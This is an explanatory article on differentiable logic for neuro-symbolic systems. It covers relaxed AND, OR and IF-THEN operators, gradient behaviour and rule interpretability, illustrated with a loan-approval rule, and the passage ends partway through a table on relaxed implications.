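# Differentiable logic: training the rules of a neuro-symbolic system while keeping them readable

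## Why rules need relaxing before they can be trained

Differentiable logic is a family of methods for training systems of logical rules much as neural networks are trained. In a conventional rule system, statements are either true or false. Differentiable logic replaces these two values with numbers between 0 and 1 and turns AND, OR, NOT and IF-THEN into smooth functions of those numbers, so that a learning algorithm can adjust the system in small steps from examples. The methods belong to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists six systems of this kind, including DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and Logical Neural Networks, and describes each as making a different fragment of logic differentiable or probabilistic.

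Interest in trainable rule systems comes from the faults of two older ways to build a decision system. In an expert system, specialists write the rules by hand. People can read these rules, but Towell and Shavlik (1994) point out in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* that a complete and correct set is extremely hard to write for most real tasks, and that once many rules interact, it becomes difficult to predict the effect of changing one. A neural network learns from examples instead, but it is often very difficult to interpret after training. A rule system that learned from examples and stayed readable would avoid both problems. Advocates often add that people could audit such a system because they could read it.

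### A rule for approving loans

Suppose a lender decides applications by one rule:

approve(x) IF stable_income(x) AND NOT recent_default(x)

Here x stands for any applicant. Each of the three statements, such as recent_default(x), is an atom, meaning that it contains no logical connectives and is true or false of a given applicant. The property an atom names is its predicate. The rule is an IF-THEN statement, written here with the conclusion first. The conclusion, approve(x), is the head, and the condition, which combines the other two atoms, is the body.

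The lender might copy the value of the predicate recent_default from a credit record. For stable_income, it might count the months m of steady pay the applicant has had and compare m with a threshold t, set at 24. A neural network could instead compute stable_income from bank statements, using thousands of adjustable numbers where the threshold rule has only t.

Suppose the lender follows the rule and rejects an applicant with 20 months of steady pay and no default. Another lender accepts her, and she repays in full. Her case is some evidence that 24 months is too strict. To learn from it, the first lender needs to know which way to move t, and how far.

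### Why true and false give no gradient

Gradient descent is the standard way to train neural networks. The designer first picks a loss, a number that measures how wrong the system is. For one applicant, a common choice is L = ½(y − a)², where a is the system's answer and y is the right one, here 1. The algorithm then computes the derivative of L with respect to each adjustable number, which is the rate at which L changes as that number increases. Together, these derivatives form the gradient. The algorithm moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over many examples.

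This procedure fails on the loan rule. For the applicant with 20 months of pay, the answer is 0 at every threshold above 20 and 1 at every threshold of 20 or below. Moving t from 24 to 23.9 does not change the answer, so the derivative is zero and the algorithm leaves t where it is. At t = 20 the answer jumps and the derivative does not exist. Averaging over many applicants does not help, because the total loss is still flat between jumps. Boolean connectives have no derivative at all, since a connective such as AND is defined for only four pairs of inputs. Training also cannot adjust a rule's inclusion by a small amount, because the rule is either in the rule book or out of it.

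Relaxing a rule means giving each atom a truth value from 0 to 1, instead of only true or false, and replacing each connective with a continuous function. This function, called a relaxation, accepts any values from 0 to 1 and gives the same result as the Boolean operation when all its inputs are exactly 0 or 1.

The lender can set the truth value of stable_income to σ((m − t)/2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With m = 20 and t = 24, this gives σ(−2), or about 0.12. The applicant's recent_default is 0, so its negation is 1. The standard relaxations of AND return the other input unchanged when one input is 1, so her truth value for approve is also about 0.12.

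This time her truth value has a nonzero derivative with respect to t, −½ × 0.12 × 0.88, or about −0.052. The derivative of the loss is (0.12 − 1) × (−0.052), or about 0.046. Because this is positive, lowering the threshold lowers the loss. With a step size of 20, gradient descent takes t from 24 to about 23.1, and her truth value rises to 0.18. Applicants who met the threshold and then defaulted push t up, and training settles on a value that balances the two effects.

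The closer a relaxed system gets to plain true and false, the less gradient it tends to have for cases well away from the boundary. Dividing by 0.5 instead of 2 inside the logistic function makes the curve steeper and brings the predicate closer to a yes or no, but it also shrinks the derivative for this applicant about seventyfold, because she is now far out on the flat part of the curve.

### Four things to train

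Once the rule is smooth, a designer can choose what to adjust, and each choice has a quite different effect on the rule a person reads.

The example above trained the predicates. Moving the threshold changed who counts as having a stable income, but the words of the rule stayed the same. If a neural network computes the predicate, the same gradient passes through the rule and into the network.

A designer can also attach a trainable number, called a rule weight, to an atom in a rule. The weight determines how much that atom counts towards the conclusion, so a recent default might count three times as much as an unstable income. Logical Neural Networks, a design from IBM, work this way.

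The choice among rules can also be relaxed. Suppose the lender is unsure which of three candidate rules is right: the original, "approve IF stable_income" or "approve IF NOT recent_default". Each candidate gets a selection weight, say 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the system's answer is the weighted average of their conclusions. An applicant with a stable income and a recent default satisfies only the second candidate, so the answer is 0.3. Training shifts weight towards the candidates that predict outcomes best, which is the idea behind differentiable inductive logic programming. After training, people usually want one definite rule. Rounding turns the soft system, which has continuous values and weights, into a crisp system of definite rules and plain truth values.

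The logical operators can also have trainable parameters. Many functions match AND when truth values are 0 or 1 but differ in between. For two atoms with truth value 0.6 each, three textbook versions return 0.6, 0.36 and 0.2. Training can choose a function from a family of such relaxations by adjusting its parameters. Nauck and Nürnberger (2013) report in *Neuro-fuzzy Systems* that Miyoshi and colleagues adapted the parameters of relaxed ANDs and ORs in 1993 by backpropagation, the usual method for computing gradients in a neural network.

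Of the parts that can be trained, only the choice among rules changes the written rules. Training a predicate, a rule weight or an operator can change who gets a loan while "approve IF stable_income AND NOT recent_default" stays as the lender wrote it.

### From logical neurons to trained rules

Researchers connected neurons to logic before they trained either. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the "all-or-none" character of nervous activity, meaning that a neuron either fires or does not. They concluded that propositional logic can describe neural events, and that for any logical expression meeting certain conditions, there is a net that behaves as the expression describes. Each unit in such a net has a hard threshold, so its output is flat on both sides of the jump, as in the loan rule.

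Engineers began using values between true and false through fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. A fuzzy set has a membership function that gives the degree to which a value belongs to the set, such as the degree to which 20 months of pay counts as "stable". *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) traces early fuzzy rule-based systems to the expert-system tradition, in which human experts wrote their knowledge as IF-THEN rules and fuzzy sets linked the words in those rules to numbers.

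Designing these systems by hand was slow. If a fuzzy controller performed badly, the engineer changed its rules or membership functions and tried again, which Nauck and Nürnberger describe as trial and error. Around 1990 researchers therefore began to borrow learning methods from neural networks, and called the results neuro-fuzzy systems. One of the first and most popular was Jang's ANFIS (1991). It uses only differentiable functions, so gradient descent applies directly. Backpropagation adjusts the membership functions in the body of each rule, and a least-squares fit sets the numerical formula in its conclusion.

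Accuracy and interpretability came into conflict almost at once. Many early systems learned by changing the weights on the network's connections, which later work found made the results hard to interpret. For example, the same word can come to stand for different membership functions in different rules. The design of NEFCON, a controller that Nauck proposed in 1994, prevented this. NEFPROX, which applies the same principles to function approximation, is typically less accurate than ANFIS. In *Adaptive Rule Weights in Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, Nauck (2000) argued against attaching weights to fuzzy rules at all. He showed that an equivalent change to the fuzzy sets can replace such a weight, and that the replacement reveals how the weight affected the rule base. The 2017 paper still listed the loss of interpretability among the main problems of fuzzy systems extracted from data.

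Towell and Shavlik's KBANN made the McCulloch and Pitts construction trainable. They said that others had already described how to translate rules into neurons, and that their own contribution was to train the resulting network. The translation gives every atom without a NOT a link of weight 4 and every negated atom a link of weight −4. The unit for the conclusion gets a bias of (P − ½) × 4, which is subtracted from its input, where P is the number of atoms without a NOT. For the loan rule, P is 1 and the bias is 2, so the unit's output is σ(4 × stable_income − 4 × recent_default − 2).

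| stable_income | recent_default | Boolean rule | Input minus bias | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | approve | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | refuse | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | refuse | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | refuse | −6 | 0.002 |

Strictly speaking, this approximates the rule rather than relaxing it, because the outputs are not exactly 0 and 1. With a cut-off at 0.5, it gives the correct truth value in all four cases.

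KBANN next adds links of near-zero weight from inputs that the rules ignore, so that these inputs can gain influence during training, and runs backpropagation. A network made from rules starts out with confident units, which lie on the flat part of the curve, so under the usual squared error they barely change even when they are wrong. For example, suppose the applicant in the last row of the table repaid. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the unit's input contains the factor a(1 − a), which is about 0.0025 at this output. Towell and Shavlik switched to cross-entropy loss, for which that factor cancels and the derivative (with natural logarithms) is just a − y. This makes the derivative for this applicant about 400 times larger.

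They tested KBANN on two problems in DNA analysis. For one of them, recognising the promoter sequences that precede genes, the rules drawn from the biological literature identified none of 53 promoters. After training, KBANN classified unseen examples better than the learning systems they compared it with, including EITHER, which edits symbolic rules directly and needs no gradient. Rules can therefore be repaired from data without relaxation. Relaxation worked better in these experiments, but they covered only two data sets from one science and were run by the method's own designers.

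Training can change what a gate computes. Suppose it weakens the link from recent_default, changing its weight from −4 to −1.5, and leaves the rest of the loan unit unchanged. An applicant with a stable income and a recent default now scores σ(0.5), about 0.62, and gets the loan. The unit no longer computes "AND NOT recent_default", although its label and wiring are unchanged. In *Logical Neural Networks*, Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020) object that, under this approach, the neurons of the final model do not necessarily keep behaving as logical gates. Their own design constrains the neurons so that they do.

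Towell and Shavlik were more optimistic. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, a companion paper on extracting rules from trained KBANN networks, they named two assumptions behind almost every extraction method: that training does not significantly shift the meaning of the units, and that trained units are always close to 0 or 1. They reported that both held in their own trained networks. However, the extracted rules were even further from the originals. An original rule required an exact string of DNA letters, while one extracted rule compares a weighted sum of four letter counts with a threshold of 10. They called the result "somewhat murky" but vastly more comprehensible than the original network of 3,000 links. They also proposed a penalty on moving weights away from their starting values, mainly to keep trained networks interpretable, but did not use it in the 1994 paper's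 experiments.

### The argument that readable rules make a system auditable

Despite these early difficulties, researchers still hope that a trained system can remain open to inspection. Riegel and colleagues say that every neuron in their network has a meaning as part of a formula. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of 273 studies that combine symbols with deep learning, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) argue that rules and similar artefacts suit legal demands for transparency especially well. They match these artefacts to particular duties, such as a lender's duty to give reasons to a refused applicant, and recommend logging the path of rules behind each decision as audit evidence. They also found few studies with human subjects.

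Put in full, the reasoning runs from "people can read the rules" to "people can audit the system", and it needs four premises:

1. The rule shown is the rule that runs.
2. A person can follow it.
3. Its symbols mean what their names say.
4. The first three survive tuning.

The first premise concerns fidelity, or how closely the displayed rule reproduces the decisions of the system in use. A lender might show an auditor the crisp loan rule but use the soft system, with its weights and intermediate truth values, to decide applications. The premise holds to the extent that the rule and the system give the same answers.

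To understand a rule, an auditor should be able to work out what it implies for a given applicant, and which fact would have to change for the decision to change. This is easy for a rule with two atoms and no weights, but a real system may have hundreds of rules, whose weights also affect the result.

The third premise concerns the concept that each predicate's name is supposed to refer to. If a neural network computes recent_default but has learned to respond to the applicant's postcode, the displayed rule can match the running system perfectly and be readable to anyone, yet the auditor will still believe something false about why people are refused. Li and colleagues observe a version of this in systems where a language model supplies the facts and a logical engine draws the conclusions. A valid derivation from a premise that misrepresents its source gives a wrong answer just as convincingly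 as faulty reasoning does.

In the fourth premise, tuning means any further gradient training after the rules were first written or learned. For example, an auditor examines the loan system in January. By March, the lender has trained it on two more months of repayments, and the threshold, the weights and perhaps the selected rule have changed. The January audit still applies only if the displayed rule still matches the system, a person can still follow it, and stable_income and recent_default still identify the people their names suggest.

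## Relaxed AND, OR and NOT

Relaxed NOT is usually defined as NOT a = 1 − a, so if recent_default has a truth value of 0.3, its negation has a truth value of 0.7. AND can be relaxed in more ways, and a system that uses one version can learn from cases where a system that uses another gets no gradient.

Designers usually pick AND from the triangular norms, or t-norms. A t-norm is a function T that takes two truth values, returns a third, and meets four conditions:

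- Commutativity: T(a, b) = T(b, a).
- Associativity: T(a, T(b, c)) = T(T(a, b), c).
- Monotonicity: T(a, b) never falls when a or b rises.
- Identity: T(a, 1) = a.

These conditions are enough to reproduce the Boolean truth table. Identity gives T(1, 1) = 1 and T(0, 1) = 0. Monotonicity means T(0, 0) can be no higher than T(0, 1), so it is also 0. By the same reasoning, T(a, b) can be no higher than T(a, 1), which is a, and no higher than b either, so the value of a relaxed AND never exceeds the smaller of its inputs, whichever t-norm is used.

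Once AND and NOT are defined, OR follows from De Morgan's law, which makes "a or b" equivalent to "not (not a and not b)". This gives the t-conorm S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b).

Three t-norms come up repeatedly, and a theorem of Mostert and Shields helps explain why. Every continuous t-norm is either one of these three, up to a rescaling of the truth values, or a patchwork of rescaled copies of them.

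| Family | a AND b | Derivative with respect to a | a OR b | Derivative with respect to a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 1 if a < b, 0 if a > b | max(a, b) | 1 if a > b, 0 if a < b |
| Product | ab | b | a + b − ab | 1 − b |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 1 if a + b > 1, 0 if a + b < 1 | min(a + b, 1) | 1 if a + b < 1, 0 if a + b > 1 |

### The loan rule under each AND

Suppose the predicates of the loan rule give one applicant 0.9 for stable_income and 0.3 for recent_default. The inputs to AND are 0.9 and 0.7. Another applicant gets 0.2 for stable_income and 0.9 for recent_default, so her inputs are 0.2 and 0.1.

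| Applicant | AND | Truth value of approve | Derivative for stable_income | Derivative for recent_default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | Gödel | 0.7 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | Product | 0.63 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | Łukasiewicz | 0.6 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.2 and 0.9 | Gödel | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.2 and 0.9 | Product | 0.02 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 and 0.9 | Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The derivatives for recent_default are negative because of the NOT. If both applicants repay their loans elsewhere, training should raise both truth values. For the stronger applicant, the product and Łukasiewicz versions adjust both predicates. The minimum adjusts only recent_default, so a neural network that computes stable_income would learn nothing from her case. For the weaker applicant, whose case the system got badly wrong, the product version gives a small gradient and the Łukasiewicz version gives none.

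### Where the gradient goes missing

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, calculated the derivatives of a long list of relaxed operators and concluded that many of them, including some of the best known, are highly unsuitable for learning. Each of the three main families has a different problem.

The minimum passes the gradient to only one of its inputs. The same is true of any formula made only of minimums, maximums and negations, so in a formula with a thousand atoms, the computer evaluates all of them but adjusts only one. If a lender used the minimum to combine a rule's truth values over all past applicants, the whole gradient would go to the applicant who fits the rule worst, who might be a genuine exception or the result of a typing error.

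Gradient ascent on the minimum can also get stuck. Take the formula (a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c), with a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The left-hand OR has the value 0.4 and the right-hand OR has the value 0.6, so gradient ascent raises a. Once a passes 0.5, the right-hand OR becomes the smaller one, and its value is 1 − a, so the next step lowers a again. From then on, a stays around 0.5, and b and c never receive any gradient, although raising either would make a solution reachable. In van Krieken and colleagues' runs on this formula, gradient ascent found a solution from 88.8% of random starting points.

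The Łukasiewicz AND has strong derivatives wherever they are nonzero, but that region shrinks very fast as the number of inputs grows. For n inputs the function is max(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1), 0). Each input falls short of 1 by 1 − xᵢ, and the gradient is nonzero only if these shortfalls add up to less than 1. The inputs that meet this condition form one corner of the unit cube, with volume 1/n!, which is half of the cube for two inputs, 1/120 for five and about one part in 3.6 million for ten.

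Real truth values are not spread evenly over the cube, so 1/n! is not the probability that a trained system gets a gradient. The gradient does drop to zero abruptly, though. A rule with ten atoms at 0.95 each has a truth value of 0.5 and a derivative of 1 for every atom, but with ten atoms at 0.85 each, the truth value and all the derivatives are zero. The Łukasiewicz OR has a corresponding defect. On (a AND b) OR (c AND NOT a), gradient ascent succeeded from about 83.5% of starting points with the Łukasiewicz operators, while it always succeeds with the minimum and maximum.

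The Yager family of ANDs, max(1 − ((1 − a)^p + (1 − b)^p)^(1/p), 0), gives the Łukasiewicz AND at p = 1 and approaches the minimum as p grows, so p could serve as a trainable parameter. At p = 2, the stronger applicant scores 0.68, and the gradient is nonzero on 79% of the unit square for two inputs but on only about 0.25% of the unit hypercube for ten.

The product has a nonzero gradient while its inputs are above zero, but that gradient can be tiny because the derivative for each input is the product of all the others. With ten atoms at 0.8, the AND is 0.11 and each derivative is 0.13. With fifty such atoms, each derivative is below 0.00002. The gradients are weakest when several inputs are low at once, which is when the conjunction most needs correcting. Multiplying many small numbers can also give a result too small for a computer to store.

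Taking the logarithm fixes this problem. The log-product, log x₁ + … + log xₙ, is highest at the same point as the product. Its derivative for each input is 1/xᵢ, regardless of the other inputs. For the weaker applicant, whose inputs to AND are 0.2 and 0.1, the derivatives become 5 and 10 instead of 0.1 and 0.2. Maximising the log-product is the same as minimising cross-entropy loss with "true" as the target for every input.

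The log-product ranges from minus infinity to 0, so it cannot be an input to another connective and works only for the outermost AND in a formula. It also helps only when the right answer is "true". For an applicant who defaulted, cross-entropy uses the logarithm of 1 minus the product, which does not split into a sum.

### Why no t-norm keeps all the laws of logic

In Boolean logic, "A and A" means the same as "A". This law is called idempotence, and the minimum is the only t-norm that preserves it. To prove this, suppose T is a t-norm with T(a, a) = a for every a, and take any two values a ≤ b. T is monotonic, so T(a, b) is at least T(a, a) = a and at most T(a, 1) = a. Therefore T(a, b) = a, the smaller of the two values.

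Boolean logic also has the law of excluded middle, which says that "A or not A" is always true. When AND is the minimum, the matching OR is the maximum, so "A or not A" has the value max(a, 1 − a), which is only 0.5 at a = 0.5. Since the minimum is the only t-norm that keeps "A and A = A", no t-norm keeps both laws when used with its matching OR and NOT a = 1 − a. The product keeps neither law. Łukasiewicz keeps excluded middle, because a + (1 − a) is always 1, but it turns 0.6 AND 0.6 into 0.2.

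As a result, rules that are equivalent in Boolean logic can have different truth values and train differently. Suppose someone writes the loan rule with stable_income repeated by mistake, and someone else adds the empty condition "(guarantor OR NOT guarantor)". For the stronger applicant, with guarantor at 0.4, the three versions give:

| Version of the rule | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
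| Original | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| stable_income repeated | 0.7 | 0.567 | 0.5 |
| "(guarantor OR NOT guarantor)" added | 0.6 | 0.479 | 0.6 |

The repetition also makes stable_income enter in twice as many places, so its derivative rises from 0.7 to 1.26 under the product and from 1 to 2 under Łukasiewicz. Under the minimum, the empty condition is now the lowest of the three inputs, so it receives the entire gradient. Training would adjust the guarantor predicate, on which the decision does not logically depend, and leave the other two unchanged. A clerk who deletes a redundant condition to make the rule book easier to read could therefore change both who gets a loan and what the next round of training adjusts.

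In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) measured how far each family departs from classical logic. They took 22 formulas that are always true in Boolean logic and averaged the truth value of each over all possible inputs, so a perfect score is 1. For "A or not A", Łukasiewicz scores 1, the product 0.83, and the minimum and maximum 0.75. Over all 22 formulas, Łukasiewicz averages 0.93 and Gödel logic 0.60. The product averages at least 0.79, depending on which version of IF-THEN is used with it.

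The Gödel figure makes Gödel logic look worse than it is, because it includes a score of 0.50 for "A if and only if A and A", a law that the minimum keeps exactly. The score is low because the paper's IF-THEN gives full truth only when the condition is strictly less true than the conclusion. The more usual definition also gives full truth when the two are equal, which would raise this formula's score to 1.

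In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) checked the properties of six relaxed logics with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. One property is soundness, which means that a formula given the value for "true" must actually be true, and likewise for "false". The Gödel and product logics are sound, but the Łukasiewicz and Yager logics are not. The team's earlier pen-and-paper work had missed the problem with Yager.

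The Łukasiewicz OR can assign full truth to a statement when both of its conditions are false. Suppose a lender requires 24 months of steady pay or a deposit of 12 thousand, and the applicant has 20 months and 10 thousand. A common relaxation of "x ≤ y" for positive numbers subtracts the relative excess, (x − y)/(x + y), from 1 when x is larger than y. Each failed condition then has a truth value of about 0.91. The Łukasiewicz OR adds the two values and caps the sum at 1, so the requirement counts as fully met. The maximum gives 0.91 and the product's OR gives 0.99.

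Affeldt and colleagues also examined a property that Varnai and Dimarogonas call shadow-lifting. Roughly, it requires the truth value of an AND to rise whenever one of its inputs rises, so that training can make gradual progress. The exact definition requires this only at points where all the inputs are equal. The product has this property, but the minimum does not. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no relaxed AND can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once. For t-norms, the short proof about the minimum already implies this, but their result also covers functions that are not t-norms.

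### Adding noise to the minimum

Daniele and van Krieken (2025), in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, kept the minimum and tried to stop training from getting stuck. They kept it because it agrees with rounding, where values above 0.5 count as true. The minimum of two values is above 0.5 exactly when both values are, and similar statements hold for the maximum and for 1 − a. So unless a value is exactly 0.5, rounding the atoms and then applying Boolean logic gives the same result as applying the relaxed formula and then rounding.

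For an unweighted rule under the minimum, the displayed rule and the running system always give the same decision. The product and Łukasiewicz versions of AND lack this property. Suppose an applicant has 0.6 for both inputs to the loan rule, and the cut-off is 0.5. Both inputs round to true, so she satisfies the crisp rule, but the product gives her 0.36 and Łukasiewicz gives her 0.2, so under either one the system refuses her the loan.

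To analyse the training, Daniele and van Krieken put truth values on the entire number line, with positive for true, negative for false and NOT a = −a. They considered formulas that join several clauses with AND, where each clause is an OR of atoms or negated atoms. If such a formula is false, the gradient always acts on just one atom in a false clause and pushes it towards the opposite truth value. A classic kind of search program for logic puzzles similarly finds a false clause and flips an atom in it. Gradient ascent on the minimum is thus a discrete search carried out in small steps, and it can get stuck in dead ends as that search can.

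Their example is (A OR B) AND NOT B, which is true only when A is true and B is false. If A starts at −2 and B at 1, NOT B is the lower part, so training lowers B. When B reaches −0.5, A OR B is the lower part, and because B is still larger than A, training raises B again. B keeps moving back and forth across zero, and A never changes.

The remedy, called the Gödel trick, is to add fresh random noise to every atom before each step. Eventually the noise gives A a value of, say, −0.3 and B a value of −1. Then "A OR B" is the failing clause and A is its larger member, so A gets the gradient and starts to rise. If the noise comes from a logistic distribution, an atom's value can also be read as the log-odds that the atom is true.

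A variant handles choices where exactly one of several options must hold, such as the digit in a cell. It subtracts the average of the two largest noisy values from every value, so only the largest is positive. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) adapts this variant to truth values between 0 and 1 for a system that learns rules.

Daniele and van Krieken tested the trick on satisfiability problems from the standard library SATLIB. Each problem is a list of clauses, and the task is to find truth values for the atoms that make every clause true. They ran each problem 100 times. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in at least one run, for five of the eleven collections.

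| Collection | Product | Gödel | Gödel trick, logistic noise | Gödel trick, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems (UF) | 6.6 | 11.5 | 57.5 | 99.4 |
| Random problems (CBS) | 0 | 0 | 24.8 | 100.0 |
| Graph colouring (Flat) | 0 | 1.2 | 20.3 | 80.2 |
| Planning | 0 | 0 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| Hardware and software checking (BMC) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Single runs show the same contrast. On the UF problems, 74.5% of runs with uniform noise found a solution, compared with 0.9% for the plain minimum. Łukasiewicz solved none of the 1,000 smallest UF problems, and the researchers dropped it. Its shrinking gradient region probably explains the failure. Those problems have 91 clauses each, and if the atoms start at random values between 0 and 1, the clauses' total shortfall from full truth averages about 3.8. Łukasiewicz gives no gradient unless that total is below 1.

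Noise mattered much less in a task with a neural network. In Visual Sudoku, the network receives a 9 × 9 grid of handwritten digits and learns only from whether the whole grid is valid. The Gödel trick reached 62.95% accuracy, the plain minimum 61.19%, and A-NeSI, an established probabilistic method, 62.25%. Daniele and van Krieken regard these results as statistically equal. Recognition errors account for much of the limit on accuracy, since a network that classifies 99.4% of digits correctly gets all 81 right only about 61% of the time. Daniele and van Krieken also trained on separate clauses before joining them, which gave even the plain minimum more gradient. The trick's clear advantage was speed, at 8.5 minutes against 20.5 for the plain minimum, which they attribute to its efficient handling of one-digit-per-cell choices. They add that the trick can still get stuck and is no substitute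 for a modern satisfiability solver.

### Softening the minimum

Another response replaces the minimum with a weighted average that gives the lowest inputs the largest weights. This average, called a softmin, uses exponential weights, as the attention layers of neural networks do. Varnai and Dimarogonas designed an AND of this kind for signal temporal logic, a language for stating requirements on changing signals. The logic gives each requirement a margin, which is positive if the requirement holds and negative if it fails. When all the margins are positive and m is the smallest, each margin a gets the weight e^(−ν(a − m)/m), where ν is the sharpness chosen by the designer.

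For margins of 0.9 and 0.7 with ν = 1, the AND evaluates to 0.79, and its derivatives are 0.36 for the larger margin and 0.66 for the smaller. Both inputs therefore receive a gradient, and the smaller one receives more. This AND is also idempotent and shadow-lifting. Affeldt and colleagues confirmed that it is shadow-lifting by completing a proof that had covered only one of two cases.

It cannot be associative, so moving the brackets in a long AND changes its value. At sharper settings it is not monotonic either. At ν = 5, the derivative with respect to the larger margin is about −0.03, so increasing that margin makes the whole conjunction slightly less true. Shadow-lifting does not rule this out, because it concerns only equal inputs. A requirement met with a margin of exactly zero counts as true, but so does its negation, whose margin is also zero. Affeldt and colleagues could therefore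 prove soundness only for formulas without negation.

A softmin applied directly to truth values from 0 to 1 has a smaller flaw. With weights e^(−5a), "true AND false" evaluates to about 0.007 instead of 0, so the function approximates AND but is not a strict relaxation of it.

### Logic as a penalty

DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics), by Fischer and colleagues, turns a logical formula into a penalty instead of a truth value between 0 and 1. A penalty of 0 means fully true, and larger numbers mean worse violations. The condition x ≤ y has the penalty max(x − y, 0). AND adds penalties, and OR multiplies them. DL2 has no general NOT, so it rewrites "not (x ≤ y)" as "y < x" and uses the penalty for that condition.

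For an applicant with 20 months of pay and one recent default, the condition "at least 24 months" has a penalty of 4 and "at most 0 defaults" has a penalty of 1, so their conjunction has a penalty of 5. The sum has a derivative of 1 with respect to each part, so every input gets a gradient, and that gradient doesn't shrink as the conjunction gets longer. However, the sum depends on the units. If the lender counts pay in days, the same four-month shortfall has a penalty of about 120, which is far larger than the default's penalty of 1. Repeating a condition also doubles its penalty.

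Researchers mostly use DL2 to train neural networks that should obey a constraint. The total loss is a weighted sum of the usual prediction loss and the penalty. T-norms can be used the same way, with 1 minus the truth value as the penalty. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan's *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), an early comparison, found that a bad choice of penalty weight could make a logic with poor theoretical properties beat one with good properties. The 2024 study balanced the two losses automatically. It also searched for altered images that broke the constraint and trained on those.

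Both studies used photographs of German traffic signs and required the total probability the network assigned to each group of related signs, such as speed limits, to be close to 0 or 1. The 2023 study measured how often the network met this requirement on ordinary test images, and the 2024 study measured how often it did so after an attack on each image.

| Logic | Accuracy, 2023 (%) | Constraint held, 2023 (%) | Accuracy, 2024 (%) | Constraint held under attack, 2024 (%) |
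|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 89.93 | 49.97 | 98.66 | 63.61 |
| DL2 | 88.16 | 77.25 | 98.27 | 88.61 |
| Gödel | 88.38 | 74.20 | 98.32 | 93.58 |
| Product | 86.52 | 77.56 | 98.27 | 92.77 |
| Łukasiewicz | 85.26 | 78.43 | 98.05 | 94.21 |
| Yager | 87.47 | 76.47 | 98.23 | 93.08 |

Every logic helped a great deal, but the ranking did not match what the theory of gradients predicts. Łukasiewicz came first both times, even though its gradient is zero over a large region. One likely reason is that the constraint has only six parts, one per group, and the ordinary prediction loss soon makes most of them nearly true. Łukasiewicz has full-strength gradients when that happens. The four t-norms are also within 1.5 points of each other in the 2024 results. The study reports one figure per logic, chosen from the last tenth of training by its score on the test set, so small differences in rank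 mean little.

The relaxation of the atoms made a larger difference. In another experiment, Flinkow and colleagues required that small changes to an image not move any network output by more than 0.1. They varied only the translation of "≤". DL2 penalises the absolute excess, and the fuzzy version penalises the relative excess. On handwritten digits, the share of images that met the requirement under attack rose from 0.02% without the constraint to 80.82% with DL2 and 93.47% with the fuzzy version. On pictures of clothing, it rose from 0.02% to 58.14% and 86.89%. Accuracy fell in both cases. On the clothing pictures, it fell from 89.79% to 79.22% with DL2 and 75.23% with the fuzzy version.

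When a logic is used only as a loss, the trained network computes its answers without the constraint and can still violate it. Even with the best logic, the network violated the constraint on about 6% of the traffic signs under attack. A lender who trained a network this way could tell an auditor that the constraint was a goal of training and report a measured rate of compliance, but couldn't say that the constraint decides applications.

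## Relaxed IF-THEN and FOR ALL

In the loan rule, IF-THEN didn't need its own truth value, because the system computed the body and copied the result to approve. It does need one when approve is computed separately. Suppose one neural network computes recent_default from bank statements, another computes approve, and the lender wants their outputs to satisfy this rule for every applicant x: IF recent_default(x) THEN NOT approve(x). The rule can now be more or less true. To train on it, the lender needs a relaxed IF-THEN to give the rule a truth value for each applicant, and a relaxed FOR ALL to combine those values into one number.

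### Two ways to relax IF-THEN

In Boolean logic, "IF a THEN c" means the same as "NOT a OR c", where a is the truth value of the condition and c is that of the conclusion. An S-implication relaxes this formula to S(1 − a, c), where S is the relaxed OR. The product's OR gives (1 − a) + c − (1 − a)c, which simplifies to 1 − a + ac, the Reichenbach implication.

An R-implication comes from AND instead. Anyone who knows a and "IF a THEN c" can infer c, so those two statements together should be no truer than c. The R-implication is therefore the largest truth value z for which T(a, z) ≤ c. When T is the product, this condition is az ≤ c, so the largest z is 1 if a ≤ c and c/a otherwise. This is the Goguen implication.

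| Family | S-implication | R-implication |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | max(1 − a, c) | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c |
| Product | 1 − a + ac | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + c, 1) | min(1 − a + c, 1) |

R-implications always make "IF a THEN a" fully true, while the Reichenbach form gives it a truth value of only 0.75 at a = 0.5. Logicians who work with t-norms usually prefer R-implications, but the derivatives matter more for training. Van Krieken and colleagues compared the derivatives using an example from philosophy, "all ravens are black", written as FOR ALL x, IF raven(x) THEN black(x).

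The table below covers two objects. The first might be a black raven, with 0.6 for raven and 0.5 for black. The second is almost certainly neither a raven nor black.

| raven and black | IF-THEN | Truth value of the rule | Derivative for raven | Derivative for black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | Reichenbach | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | Goguen | 0.83 | −1.39 | 1.67 |
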